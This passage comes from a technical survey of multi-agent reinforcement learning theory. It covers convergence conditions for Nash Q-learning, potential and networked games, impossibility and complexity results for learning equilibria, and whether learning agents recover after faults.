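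The condition also applies to the estimated games, which change throughout training, so it can't be verified from the true game alone. Later versions of the method, including *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) and *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024), still assume this condition.

The saddle-point condition builds the safety reading of equilibrium into the assumptions. If the final stage games all have saddle points, each agent's policy secures its equilibrium payoff whatever the others do, by the argument used for Shapley's operator. A global optimum does not give this protection. If the five robots used Nash Q-learning, they would learn to lift the crate together and earn 10, but if one stopped lifting, everyone's reward would fall to 1.

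### Zero-sum games on networks

Some games with many players keep part of the structure of two-player zero-sum games. In a networked zero-sum game, each link of a network joins two players, and a player's reward is the sum of its rewards from its links. All players' rewards add up to zero, although the two rewards on a single link need not.

Ma, whose optimistic method with an entropy penalty was described earlier, proves that the current policies in such a game reach a gap of ε after about N²H³ ln A/ε updates, ignoring other logarithmic factors. N is the number of players, H the number of steps in an episode, and A the largest number of actions. Doubling the number of players roughly quadruples the bound.

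The theorem allows only players linked to all the others to influence the state, and each change must depend on the action of one such player, chosen at random. If there is no such player, nobody's actions may affect the state. The players must also know the rewards and transition probabilities, and share their policies with one another after each update. Ma tested the method on ten random games with three players, two states and five steps, where it reached about the same gap as a method that solves each state's game separately.

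The result covers only episodes of fixed length. Ma cites a proof that, in discounted games without a fixed end, finding equilibria in stationary policies is computationally hard even with this network structure.

As in other zero-sum games with three players, an equilibrium may not protect a player when another player changes policy. Suppose player 2 always receives 0 and chooses which of players 1 and 3 receives +1 and which receives −1. The rewards come from interactions between pairs and add up to zero, so the theorem applies. Every policy of player 2 is part of an equilibrium, because player 2 has nothing to gain or lose. If player 2 switches policy, player 1's reward can fall from +1 to −1, and player 1 can't prevent it.

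### Potential games with hidden states

Agents often see only part of the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves convergence when each agent has its own hidden state, which only its own actions affect. The agents influence one another only through their rewards, which must have a potential at every step.

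An agent that can't see its state may need its whole history to choose well. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid this by assuming that old information fades. Suppose two versions of the agents start with different beliefs about the hidden state. After each new action and observation, the difference between their beliefs must shrink by at least a factor of 1 − ρ. An agent can then use only its last m observations, and the error in its payoff is at most

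4H²(1 − ρ)^(m − 1).

With H = 10 and ρ = 0.9, a window of six observations keeps this error to 0.004.

Every observation must also have a probability of at least β in every state. This rules out perfect sensors, though agents that have them can add noise to meet the condition. The policies used during training must visit the histories that a best response would visit. Under these assumptions, with high probability, at least one joint policy from training is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

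The required amount of data does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it is huge. For example, if there are two agents with two actions and two observations each, ten steps, β = ε = 0.1, and all unspecified constants equal 1, a window of six observations already requires about 10³⁷ episodes before each policy update.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

A designer may want robots to cover a building evenly or to imitate how a person divides time between tasks. Such goals depend on how often an agent takes each action in each state, and a sum of per-step rewards may not capture them. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) defines games in which each agent maximises a concave function of these frequencies. Ordinary Markov games are the special case in which the function is linear. The paper proves that equilibria exist and proposes a gradient method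 to find them, but does not prove that the method converges.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* proves convergence when the agents' objectives also have a potential. The theorem covers a wider class of games, in which an agent's objective may also depend on the other agents' frequencies. Each objective must be concave in all agents' frequencies jointly and vary smoothly, and every policy must visit every state. With exact gradients, the Nash gap of the current policies tends to zero. The average gap over training falls to ε after on the order of 1/ε² steps, so a policy drawn at random from training has an expected gap of at most ε.

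Agents that learn from their own experience need on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, or 1/ε⁴ with a simulator that they can start in any state. If an agent's objective depends on the others' frequencies, the agents have to share their estimates of these frequencies, which is unnecessary in ordinary Markov potential games.

### Methods and conditions compared

All the results below assume finitely many states and actions, and all agents must follow the stated method during training.

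| Game class | Method | What converges | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov potential games (Leonardos and colleagues) | Independent policy gradient | Some policy within about 1/ε² exact steps, or 1/ε⁶ sampled ones | Exact potential; starts that cover all states |
| Near-potential games (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Independent value estimates, slower policy updates | Current policies, to a set whose size depends on κ | Small κ; every state reachable in one step |
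| General-sum games (Hu and Wellman) | Nash Q-learning | Values, in the limit | Global optimum, or saddle point, in every stage game |
| Networked zero-sum games (Ma) | Optimistic steps with entropy penalty | Current policies, about 1/ε updates | Pairwise rewards; restricted transitions; fixed length; known game |
| Partially observed potential games (Jordan and Kamgarpour) | Gradual best responses to recent observations | Some policy from training | Separate hidden states; fading memory; noisy observations |
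| Convex games with a potential (*Convex Markov Games and Beyond*) | Policy gradient | Current policies in the limit; average gap after about 1/ε² exact steps | Joint concavity; smoothness; all states visited |

### Checking a real task

A shared reward is the easiest condition to check because developers can see it in the code. If each agent also has a private reward between −c and c per step, an agent's gain from changing its policy differs from the team's gain by at most 2c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the joint policy that is best for the team is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.02, though learning may not find it.

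For other rewards, four evaluations can rule out an exact potential. The test uses two policies for each of two agents and holds everyone else fixed. The first agent switches to its second policy, and then the second agent does the same. The first agent then returns to its original policy, followed by the second. If the game has an exact potential Φ, the switching agents' gains must add up to zero, because Φ ends where it began. In Chicken, starting with both drivers leaving, the total is 1 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 0. In matching pennies, each switch can turn a loss into a win, a gain of 2, so the total is 8.

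A total of zero proves little, because other policies may fail the test, but a total far from zero shows that the game is far from a potential game. If every agent's gain were within α of the change in Φ, the total could not exceed 4α, so α must be at least 2 in matching pennies, where the largest gain is also 2. Maheshwari and colleagues note that when the game is small and its rules are known, a linear programme with infinitely many constraints gives the smallest possible κ.

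A game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, where agent A receives 2 in the first state and agent B receives 2 in the second, whatever they do. If the agents choose the same action, the state stays the same; otherwise it switches. Each state's rewards are constant, so they trivially have a potential. But each agent wants to be in the state that rewards it, so in either state one agent wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, as in matching pennies. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium, whereas every Markov potential game has one. A potential in every state is enough if the agents' actions don't affect how the state changes.

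Covering the states is easier in a simulator, where developers can start episodes anywhere, than on physical robots. For Nash Q-learning, developers can record the stage games during training and test each one for a global optimum or a saddle point, but they can't tell whether the theorem applied until training has finished.

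## Can any learning rule converge in every game?

The convergence proofs in the last two sections apply only to games with special structure, such as opposed interests or a shared potential. A learning rule that reached equilibrium in every game would make these conditions unnecessary. Some rules come close, but only by searching at random, and every rule probably takes impractically long in some games.

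### Shapley's cycling game

Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past play, can cycle forever in Shapley's 1964 game. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. In one version, the first player wins a point if the numbers match, and the second wins a point if its number is one higher than the first player's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3.

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
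|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and expect 1/3.

Suppose fictitious play starts with the first player on 1 and the second on 2, and an indifferent player repeats its last choice. The second player wins the first round, so the first player moves to 2 and starts winning. Two rounds later the second player moves to 3, and four rounds after that the first player also moves to 3. The runs between switches last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66 and 98 rounds, and eventually each is about 1.47 times as long as the one before.

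The latest run therefore always makes up about a third of the history, so the averages never settle. Between rounds 184 and 282, the second player's frequency of choosing 3 rises from 42 to 62 per cent, and it later falls again. One player or the other wins each round, so together they earn 1 a round, more than the 2/3 they would earn at the equilibrium.

### Learners that ignore each other's payoffs

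Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that the problem goes far beyond fictitious play. Their theorem, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), concerns rules with these properties:

- Time is continuous, and the players' current mixed strategies alone determine how fast each strategy changes. The rule uses no memory and no randomness.
- A player's rate of change may depend on its own payoffs but not on anyone else's. Hart and Mas-Colell call such a rule uncoupled.
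- The rates vary smoothly with the strategies, meaning that they are continuously differentiable.
- Play stops at the equilibrium and converges to it from elsewhere. Close to the equilibrium, the pull inward must already appear in the linear approximation of the rule.

No rule has all these properties in every game, even if it only has to work in games with a single equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows why. As before, x and y measure how far each player leans towards heads, so the matching player's payoff is xy and the opponent's is −xy. The matching player changes x at a rate f(x, y). If the opponent's payoff becomes −(x − k)y, for some k between −1 and 1, the only equilibrium moves to x = k, y = 0, so x and y must both stay constant there. But the matching player's payoff hasn't changed, and its rule can't depend on the opponent's payoff, so f(k, 0) must be zero in the original game too.

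This holds for every k, so f is zero along the whole line y = 0, and a small change in x alone doesn't affect it. By the same argument, a small change in y alone doesn't affect the opponent's rate at x = 0. Near the equilibrium, the linear approximation is therefore

dx/dt = by and dy/dt = cx,

for some constants b and c. If b and c have opposite signs, play circles the equilibrium. If they have the same sign, almost all nearby play moves away. Neither player has a force that corrects its own error, because a player whose opponent is at equilibrium is indifferent between its actions.

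Rules that break one of the assumptions can do better. Optimistic gradient steps converge in matching pennies because they also use the previous position. Randomness helps even more. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note that a random uncoupled rule from a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell almost certainly reaches approximate equilibria. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) cite other random uncoupled rules whose probabilities converge to an equilibrium in every game without payoff ties. Such rules typically keep experimenting until no player sees much to gain from a change, which can take an extremely long time.

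### The computational barrier

Much of this slowness is probably unavoidable, because finding an equilibrium is computationally hard. The problem belongs to a class called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

In the standard example of a PPAD problem, one-way links join a huge set of points, with at most one link into each point and one out of it. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where some path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path never revisits a point and there are finitely many points. But following the path may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

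Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as computer scientists proved in 2006. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. Finding an approximate equilibrium, in which players with n actions each may gain up to 1/nᶜ by switching strategies, is also PPAD-hard for any fixed c > 0, according to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023).

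If a learning rule always reached an equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps, and each step took polynomial time, a computer could find an equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating all the players. So unless P = PPAD, every deterministic rule with polynomial-time steps needs more than a polynomial number of them to converge in some two-player games. A similar conclusion holds for randomized rules under a slightly stronger assumption. A team training agents in a general-sum game therefore can't assume that a long run has reached an equilibrium.

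### Independent learning in Markov games

No-regret learning avoids this barrier in one-shot games because its goal is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Foster and colleagues asked whether agents in a general-sum Markov game could also reach low regret quickly if they all ran the same algorithm independently.

They measure regret against every fixed policy, including those that use the history of the episode. Such policies can earn much more than policies that use only the current state. In one example, the opponent picks 1 or 2 at random and repeats its choice in a second step. The agent receives 1/2 in the first step if the opponent picks 1, and another 1/2 if it matches the opponent in the second. An agent without memory matches half the time and expects 1/2 in total, while an agent with memory can infer the opponent's choice from its first reward, match it every time and expect 3/4.

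Foster and colleagues prove three limits on learning with low regret:

- With two agents whose policies use only the current state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee it unless P = PPAD.
- With three agents, the same is true if policies may use the history, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems.
- If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of queries to the game that grows exponentially with the number of agents. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

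The first two limits hold even if a central planner knows the game and chooses everyone's policies, as long as the agents randomise separately.

To prove the two-agent result, Foster and colleagues turn a matrix game into a Markov game by repeating it many times in each episode. Suppose an algorithm produces a list of joint policies with low regret, and one is drawn at random for an episode. A player can use the opponent's early moves to predict its later ones, then best-respond for the rest of the episode. Low regret means that neither player could gain much this way, which is possible only if, under some joint policy in the list, the players at some point in the episode play close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. One could find that equilibrium by searching the list, so a fast algorithm for low regret would also give a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria.

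The limits don't apply if regret is measured only against policies without memory, or if the agents share a source of random numbers. Agents that share random numbers can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium and then use the numbers to play it.

### A topological obstacle

The computational results still allow for rules that converge very slowly. Milionis and colleagues show that in some games even these can fail, for a reason unrelated to computing time. Their result covers any continuous rule that determines the players' next mixed strategies from the current ones, without randomness or memory, even if the players know each other's payoffs.

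The proof uses this game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. Changing one player's action at a time leads from top-left to top-right, centre-right, centre-middle, bottom-middle, bottom-left and back to top-left. Every mixture between consecutive cells is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

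The set of all mixed strategies is a solid shape without holes. If play from every starting point flowed to the loop of equilibria in an orderly way, the flow would squeeze this solid onto a ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere, or play must be able to leave the equilibria.

"Orderly" here means that the chain recurrent points are exactly the equilibria, as Milionis and colleagues require. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges. The requirement excludes cycles, and also learning rules that only just avoid cycling. The theorem is that no learning rule meets this requirement in the game above.

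The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain a coincidence. If the row player chooses centre, the column player gets 0 from all three actions. A two-player game is non-degenerate if no mixture of k actions has more than k best responses, and almost all games meet this condition. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that meets the requirement. It picks one equilibrium and moves everyone straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium.

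The impossibility also extends to approximate equilibria, for a non-negligible set of games. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09. But this version rules out only learning rules whose chain recurrent points are exactly the set of all ε-equilibria. Many of these games are non-degenerate, so the straight-line rule still leads to an exact equilibrium in them. The extended theorem therefore doesn't show that players can't get close to equilibrium.

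### What changed in 2026

Moving straight to an equilibrium is hardly learning, because someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore ask whether each step of a convergent rule can be quick to compute, even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. They also drop the strictest part of the earlier notion of convergence, which treats connected equilibria as a single target. Under their weaker notions, the straight-line rule converges even in degenerate games.

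The second convergent rule divides the strategy space into regions and moves play in each region towards that region's equilibrium, blending the directions near the borders. Neither rule's steps can be computed quickly unless some widely believed conjectures about computation are false.

For the straight-line rule, the proof is short. A single step gives the direction of an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. So if the step could be computed in polynomial time, an equilibrium could be too.

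They also prove that PPAD would equal CLS, a class thought to be smaller, if a learning rule of any form had a progress score that improved at every step until play reached an equilibrium, and if both the step and the score were quick to compute. Finding an equilibrium would then be a problem of local improvement, like climbing a hill. The proof assumes that the rule reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps, but many learning rules only approach one.

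| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The straight-line rule can't have quick steps in all games unless P = PPAD | Proved |
| The region rule can't have quick steps in all non-degenerate games unless NP = RP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for many famous hard problems | Proved |
| No convergent rule can have both quick steps and a quick progress score in all games unless PPAD = CLS | Proved, for rules that finish in finitely many steps |
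| No convergent rule of any kind can have quick steps in all games unless P = PPAD | Conjectured |

The conjecture doesn't follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because a rule whose steps are quick to compute might still take exponentially long to converge. Biggar and colleagues also give a reason to expect the conjecture to be hard to prove. The usual approach would be to query a supposed convergent rule at a few points and compute an equilibrium from its answers. They prove that if P ≠ PPAD, this can fail, because some convergent rules give answers that one could compute without the rule.

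### Most large games are easier

These impossibility results concern worst-case games, whereas Johnston and colleagues count how often a simple rule succeeds among all games with a given number of players and actions. They consider only pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, in one-shot games where no player is indifferent between two of its actions.

Their rule is the best-response dynamic with inertia. In each round, every player switches to a best response to the previous round with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats its last action. In Chicken, suppose both drivers stay and each reconsiders with probability 1/2. There is a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them switches, which produces an equilibrium. If both switch, they both leave, and the next round again has a 1/2 chance of producing an equilibrium. Without inertia, they would switch together forever.

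For games with many players and relatively few actions per player, Johnston and colleagues prove that the rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a small fraction of the games that have one. This fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. In a typical large game, most outcomes leave many players with a reason to switch actions, and most can be reached through many such switches. Play can therefore follow so many routes that every non-equilibrium outcome has some path to every pure equilibrium.

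In the exceptions, play can get stuck in a loop. Suppose that at some outcome only one player wants to switch. The others can't tell this game from one in which that player is content and the outcome is an equilibrium, so a rule that converges in every game must make them repeat their actions. If each switch leads to another outcome of this kind and the switches form a loop, play never leaves it. No uncoupled rule that uses only the last round and ignores the time can avoid such loops in every game. Remembering two rounds is enough, because each player can then see whether the others have repeated their actions.

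Several limits make this result less useful for trained agents. About 37 per cent of large games have no pure equilibrium. The rule probably needs exponential time. If the number of actions grows while the number of players stays fixed, the share of well-connected games no longer approaches 100 per cent. The count also gives every game equal weight, so potential games are vanishingly rare in it, although engineers often design tasks with a shared reward, which are potential games. The pure equilibria in these games are strict, but strictness doesn't protect an agent from another agent's mistakes.

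### What no-regret learning delivers instead

No-regret learning brings joint play in a one-shot game close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the players' separate policies can still be far from a Nash equilibrium, as they are in Shapley's game. After 282 rounds of the run above, each player's total regret is 5, or about 0.018 a round, so their joint play is almost a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if both players then used their average policies independently, the first player could gain 0.23 a round by switching to another policy.

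In general-sum Markov games, Yorulmaz and Basar give a method that approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of log T/T over T rounds of training. All agents must run the method, and each must know what its actions would earn on average against the others' current policies. The method doesn't contradict the limits that Foster and colleagues proved, because it produces a correlated policy, which the agents play using a shared random seed.

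An agent deployed among strangers shares no random seed with them. Suppose a coin toss in Chicken decides which driver is told to stay and which to leave. Each driver expects 4.5 and would expect at most 4 by committing beforehand to either action while the other follows the signal, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Without the signal, each driver independently stays half the time. Two such drivers crash in a quarter of their encounters and expect 3.75 each. Against someone who always stays, such a driver expects only 1, although it could guarantee itself 2 by always leaving.

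A coarse correlated equilibrium can even tell an agent to choose an action that is worse than another no matter what the other agents do. Suppose two robots each earn 1 if they arrive at the same one of two doors, and either can take a detour that reduces its earnings by 0.3. A signal picks a door at random and sends both robots there by the detour, so each earns 0.7. A robot that commits beforehand to going straight to one door earns only 0.5 on average, so neither gains by committing. If one robot then works with a partner that ignores the signal, taking the detour to a random door earns it 0.2 on average, while going straight to a random door would earn it 0.5. Multiplicative weights would gradually abandon the detour, but the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium allows agents to keep taking it.

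In two-player zero-sum games, average policies don't have this weakness because, by the regret argument, they approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, low regret protects an agent only while it keeps learning. If the first player in Shapley's game stops learning after round 282, it chooses 3 forever. The second player, still learning, switches to 1 in the next round, and from then on the first player earns nothing, although choosing at random would guarantee it 1/3.

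## Do learning agents return to equilibrium after a disturbance?

The first player in Shapley's game ended up with nothing because it stopped learning while its opponent continued. Whether agents keep learning also matters when a fault changes one agent's policy after training. If the other agents' policies are frozen, the game's payoffs alone determine how much they lose. If every agent keeps learning, the others adapt to the faulty agent while it adapts to them, which may or may not return them all to equilibrium.

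For agents that keep learning, mathematicians distinguish two kinds of stability:

- An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if agents that start close enough to it stay close. For any distance r, however small, there must be a starting distance from which learning never strays further than r.
- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, agents that start close enough eventually return to it.

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of all starting policies from which learning leads to it.

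A Nash equilibrium need not have either kind of stability, because its definition doesn't cover how the other agents respond after one changes its strategy. In matching pennies, agents that take infinitely small gradient steps circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, and with steps of finite size it is neither.

### Pushing one agent off a shared choice

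Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing A. The first agent's payoff rises at a rate of 2q − 1 as p rises, so gradient steps of size η give

p′ = p + η(2q − 1) and q′ = q + η(2p − 1),

with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. As in the earlier version of matching pennies where both players win if the coins match, the agents' disagreement shrinks while their common leaning, p + q − 1, grows. Even odds are an equilibrium, but with η = 0.05, a start at p = 0.51 and q = 0.5 takes both agents to A within 49 steps. The two matching outcomes are asymptotically stable, and the line p + q = 1 separates their basins.

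If both agents always choose A and a fault lowers q, the second agent's probability of choosing A, they both return to A as long as q stays above 0. If q falls to exactly 0, they are on the border between the states that lead to A and those that lead to B. They then drift towards choosing A and B with equal probability, where the slightest noise determines which one they settle on. If the first agent chooses A only 95 per cent of the time, a fault that lowers q below 5 per cent leads both agents to B.

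Agents that return to equilibrium can still lose reward on the way. After a fault that lowers q to 0.1, the first agent's chance of choosing A falls to 78 per cent before it recovers. Recovery takes 25 steps, during which each agent earns about 13 instead of 25.

The border also depends on how fast each agent learns. When the undisturbed agent starts at p = 1 and learns k times as fast as the faulty one (k ≥ 1), both end at B if the fault pushes q below (1 − 1/√k)/2.

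| Speed of the undisturbed agent | Both end at B if q falls below |
|---|---|
| Same as the faulty agent | 0 (impossible) |
| 4 times as fast | 0.25 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.45 |
| Faulty agent doesn't learn | 0.5 |

An agent that adapts quickly to a faulty partner can therefore prevent a recovery that would have happened if it had waited.

Agents can move closer to the equilibrium and still not return to it, so a team can't use that movement to judge whether they will return. From p = 0 and q = 0.8, the first step takes the agents closer to both choosing A, but they end up both choosing B because p + q is below 1. *Agentic Markets* (2025) notes the same problem in Battle of the Sexes, where two agents want to match but prefer different outcomes.

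### The better equilibrium can have the smaller basin

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each receive 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter receives 0 and the hare hunter 4. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculate exactly which starting policies lead to each equilibrium under replicator dynamics, a continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. In these dynamics, an action's probability grows at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the agent's average payoff. About 74 per cent of starting policies lead to both hunting hare, although both would earn more if they both hunted stag.

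Their formula for the border also shows how much one hunter's behaviour must change to switch which animal both end up hunting. If both hunt stag 90 per cent of the time, a fault that lowers one hunter's rate below about 35 per cent leads both to end up hunting hare. If both start at 10 per cent, one hunter's rate would have to rise above 99 per cent for both to end up hunting stag.

With gradient steps, the border is the line p + q = 4/3, where p and q are now the players' chances of hunting stag. If both start at 90 per cent, a fall in one player's chance to below 43 per cent is enough to lose the stag equilibrium. In other games, the basins differ much more between learning rules. Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, reports examples in which the same equilibrium has basins under two rules that overlap arbitrarily little. A test of recovery under one learning rule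 may therefore be poor evidence of recovery under another.

Larger games are harder to analyse. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test that uses the payoffs to certify that a starting point leads to a chosen strict equilibrium. As in the game of matching choices, one player's closeness to the equilibrium can make up for the other's distance. In one example with four actions, the players start by choosing the equilibrium action with probabilities of 10 and 96 per cent. The second player's probability falls at first, but both players reach the equilibrium.

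Hirota also simulated random games that had at least one strict equilibrium. With two actions per player, 92 per cent of starting points led to the chosen equilibrium, and the basic test certified all of them. With six actions, 57 per cent did, but the test certified only 0.1 per cent of starting points. A team can therefore rarely prove in advance that agents in such games will recover, even when they usually do.

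### Recovery from any starting point

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves that if agents explore enough, learning converges to a single resting point from every start. The agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated payoff and T is the exploration rate.

In the game of matching choices, Hussain and colleagues' condition for convergence is T > 1. After any disturbance, the agents then return to choosing at even odds, where each earns 1/2 out of a possible 1. If agents play this game with their neighbours on a ring, T > 2 is enough for any number of agents. If all N agents are linked to one another, the condition becomes T > N − 1. Hussain and colleagues suggest starting with high exploration and lowering it for as long as learning still converges.

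Methods other than exploration can also make a randomised equilibrium attract learners. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study agents that move gradually towards a smoothed best response, which includes a penalty for favouring few actions. They identify a class of randomised equilibria to which these agents return from nearby. With suitable smoothing and step size, the error after T steps shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

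At these equilibria, no small joint change in strategy can benefit every agent, ignoring the parts of each agent's payoff that it can't affect. Choosing each action half the time meets this requirement in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in the game of matching choices, where both agents gain by shifting toward the same action.

### Policy gradient in general Markov games

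*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that agents return to equilibrium after a small disturbance in Markov games with any number of agents and any relation between their payoffs. Each agent keeps a table of action probabilities and takes a gradient step on its own payoff after each episode. The proof assumes that every step of the game has some chance of being the last and that every policy visits every state.

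Let v(π) be the list of all agents' gradients at the joint policy π. Giannou and colleagues call an equilibrium π\* stable if, for every other joint policy π close enough to it,

⟨v(π), π − π\*⟩ < 0.

The brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A negative sum means the gradients point at least partly back towards π\*. In matching pennies, the sum is always zero. In the game of matching choices, it is positive when both agents are near even odds and favour the same choice.

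The rate of return depends on how strong this pull is at a distance d from the equilibrium:

| Type of equilibrium | Pull towards it | With noisy gradients | With only the agent's own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Above zero | Converges, no stated rate | Converges, no stated rate |
| Second-order stationary | At least μd, for some μ > 0 | Expected squared distance shrinks like 1/n | Expected squared distance shrinks like 1/√n |
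| Strict | At least μ, however small d is | Exact arrival after finitely many episodes | Exact arrival after finitely many episodes |

Here n is the number of episodes, and the rates apply when the agents stay near the equilibrium. At the 1/√n rate, getting ten times closer takes about 10,000 times as many episodes. Giannou and colleagues don't know of a concrete equilibrium that is second-order stationary but not strict, so only the strict case has clear applications.

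Reaching the equilibrium exactly requires a small change to the method. Each agent keeps a running total of its gradient steps and plays the valid policy nearest to that total. Once the total lies well beyond a deterministic policy, a noisy gradient estimate no longer changes what the agent does. If the steps shrink like n^(−3/4), the bound on the number of episodes grows with the fourth power of the initial distance, so doubling that distance multiplies the bound by 16.

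For any δ > 0, the agents converge to the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ if they start in a certain neighbourhood of it and their steps are small enough. The theorem doesn't give the size of this neighbourhood, so a team can't use it to tell whether the agents are likely to recover from a particular fault. The probability stays below 1 in general because a run of bad estimates can push the agents out of the basin of attraction, however close to the equilibrium they start. Smaller steps reduce this risk but slow the return.

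Shrinking step sizes also make late disturbances slow to correct. In the game of matching choices, suppose the step size at episode n is 1/n and a fault lowers q from 1 to 0.1 after a million episodes. Even with exact gradients, the agents need about 2.3 million more episodes to return. The proofs cover only policies stored as tables of probabilities, and Giannou and colleagues leave neural-network policies to future work.

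### Equilibria that survive small changes to the game

A disturbance can also change the payoffs. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies which equilibria survive such changes and whether the same equilibria attract learners. Each agent in these games chooses a point from a continuous set, such as the set of its possible action probabilities. The paper calls an equilibrium strategically robust if, for some ε > 0, it remains an equilibrium in every game whose payoff gradients differ from the original ones by less than ε. The equilibrium may be local, meaning that no agent gains by slightly changing its own choice.

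The definition compares gradients because a small change in payoffs can still give an agent a reason to leave an equilibrium. Suppose an agent chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives x, so that x = 1 is best. Subtracting ε exp(2(x − 1)/ε) changes the payoff by at most ε, but the slope at x = 1 drops from 1 to −1, and the agent now gains by reducing x. In a finite game with randomised choices, payoffs are linear in each agent's probabilities, so a small change in payoffs changes the slopes only slightly.

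The geometric test is that, for some m > 0 and every permitted direction z away from the equilibrium x\*,

⟨v(x\*), z⟩ ≤ −m‖z‖.

In other words, the gradient must point strictly against every possible move. This can happen only at a corner of the set of joint choices, because the gradient is zero at an interior equilibrium and zero in at least one direction at an equilibrium along an edge. In finite games, the equilibria that meet this condition are the strict ones, which *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) also describes as the only equilibria that survive small changes to the payoffs.

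When both agents choose A in the matching game, an agent that moves probability to B lowers its expected payoff by 1 per unit of probability moved, so the equilibrium survives fairly large changes. The margin can be much smaller. An error of 0.02 in one payoff removed the strict equilibrium at top-left in the earlier game.

Lotidis and colleagues connect this test to the follow-the-regularised-leader methods introduced earlier. They prove that if the constant step size is small enough, strategically robust equilibria attract nearby learners with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever penalty the method uses. The result holds even if the gradients are noisy or the agents have to estimate them from their own payoffs. With an entropy penalty, the distance to a strict equilibrium of a finite game shrinks exponentially.

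The converse result, for equilibria that aren't strategically robust, is weaker. If gradient noise never fades, learning converges to a given interior equilibrium with probability zero. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) also proves that noisy play can escape from the neighbourhood of a mixed equilibrium. For equilibria at the boundary, Lotidis and colleagues give an example instead of a general theorem. One agent chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives −¾x^(4/3), so x = 0 is best but the slope there is zero. With an entropy penalty, noisy learning converges to x = 0 with probability zero. With the penalty −2√x, it converges there with probability one. Convergence is therefore possible without strategic robustness, but it can depend on the penalty.

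Because these agents add up past payoffs, they are also slow to change their policies. After both choose A for 1,000 rounds of the matching game, A leads B by 1,000 in each agent's totals. If a fault then makes one agent choose B for 200 rounds, A's lead in the other agent's totals falls only to 800, and that agent hardly changes its policy. But if the first agent has switched to B permanently, the other keeps preferring A for 1,000 rounds and earns almost nothing for most of them.

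### Frozen agents and new objectives

These theorems assume that every agent keeps learning by the stated rule and that the disturbance is small. The game with the equilibrium at top-left shows what can happen when one agent stops learning. The row player earns 2 at top-left, −10 at top-right and 0 anywhere in the bottom row. The column player earns 0.01 more from left than from right if the row player chooses top, and 1 more if the row player chooses bottom.

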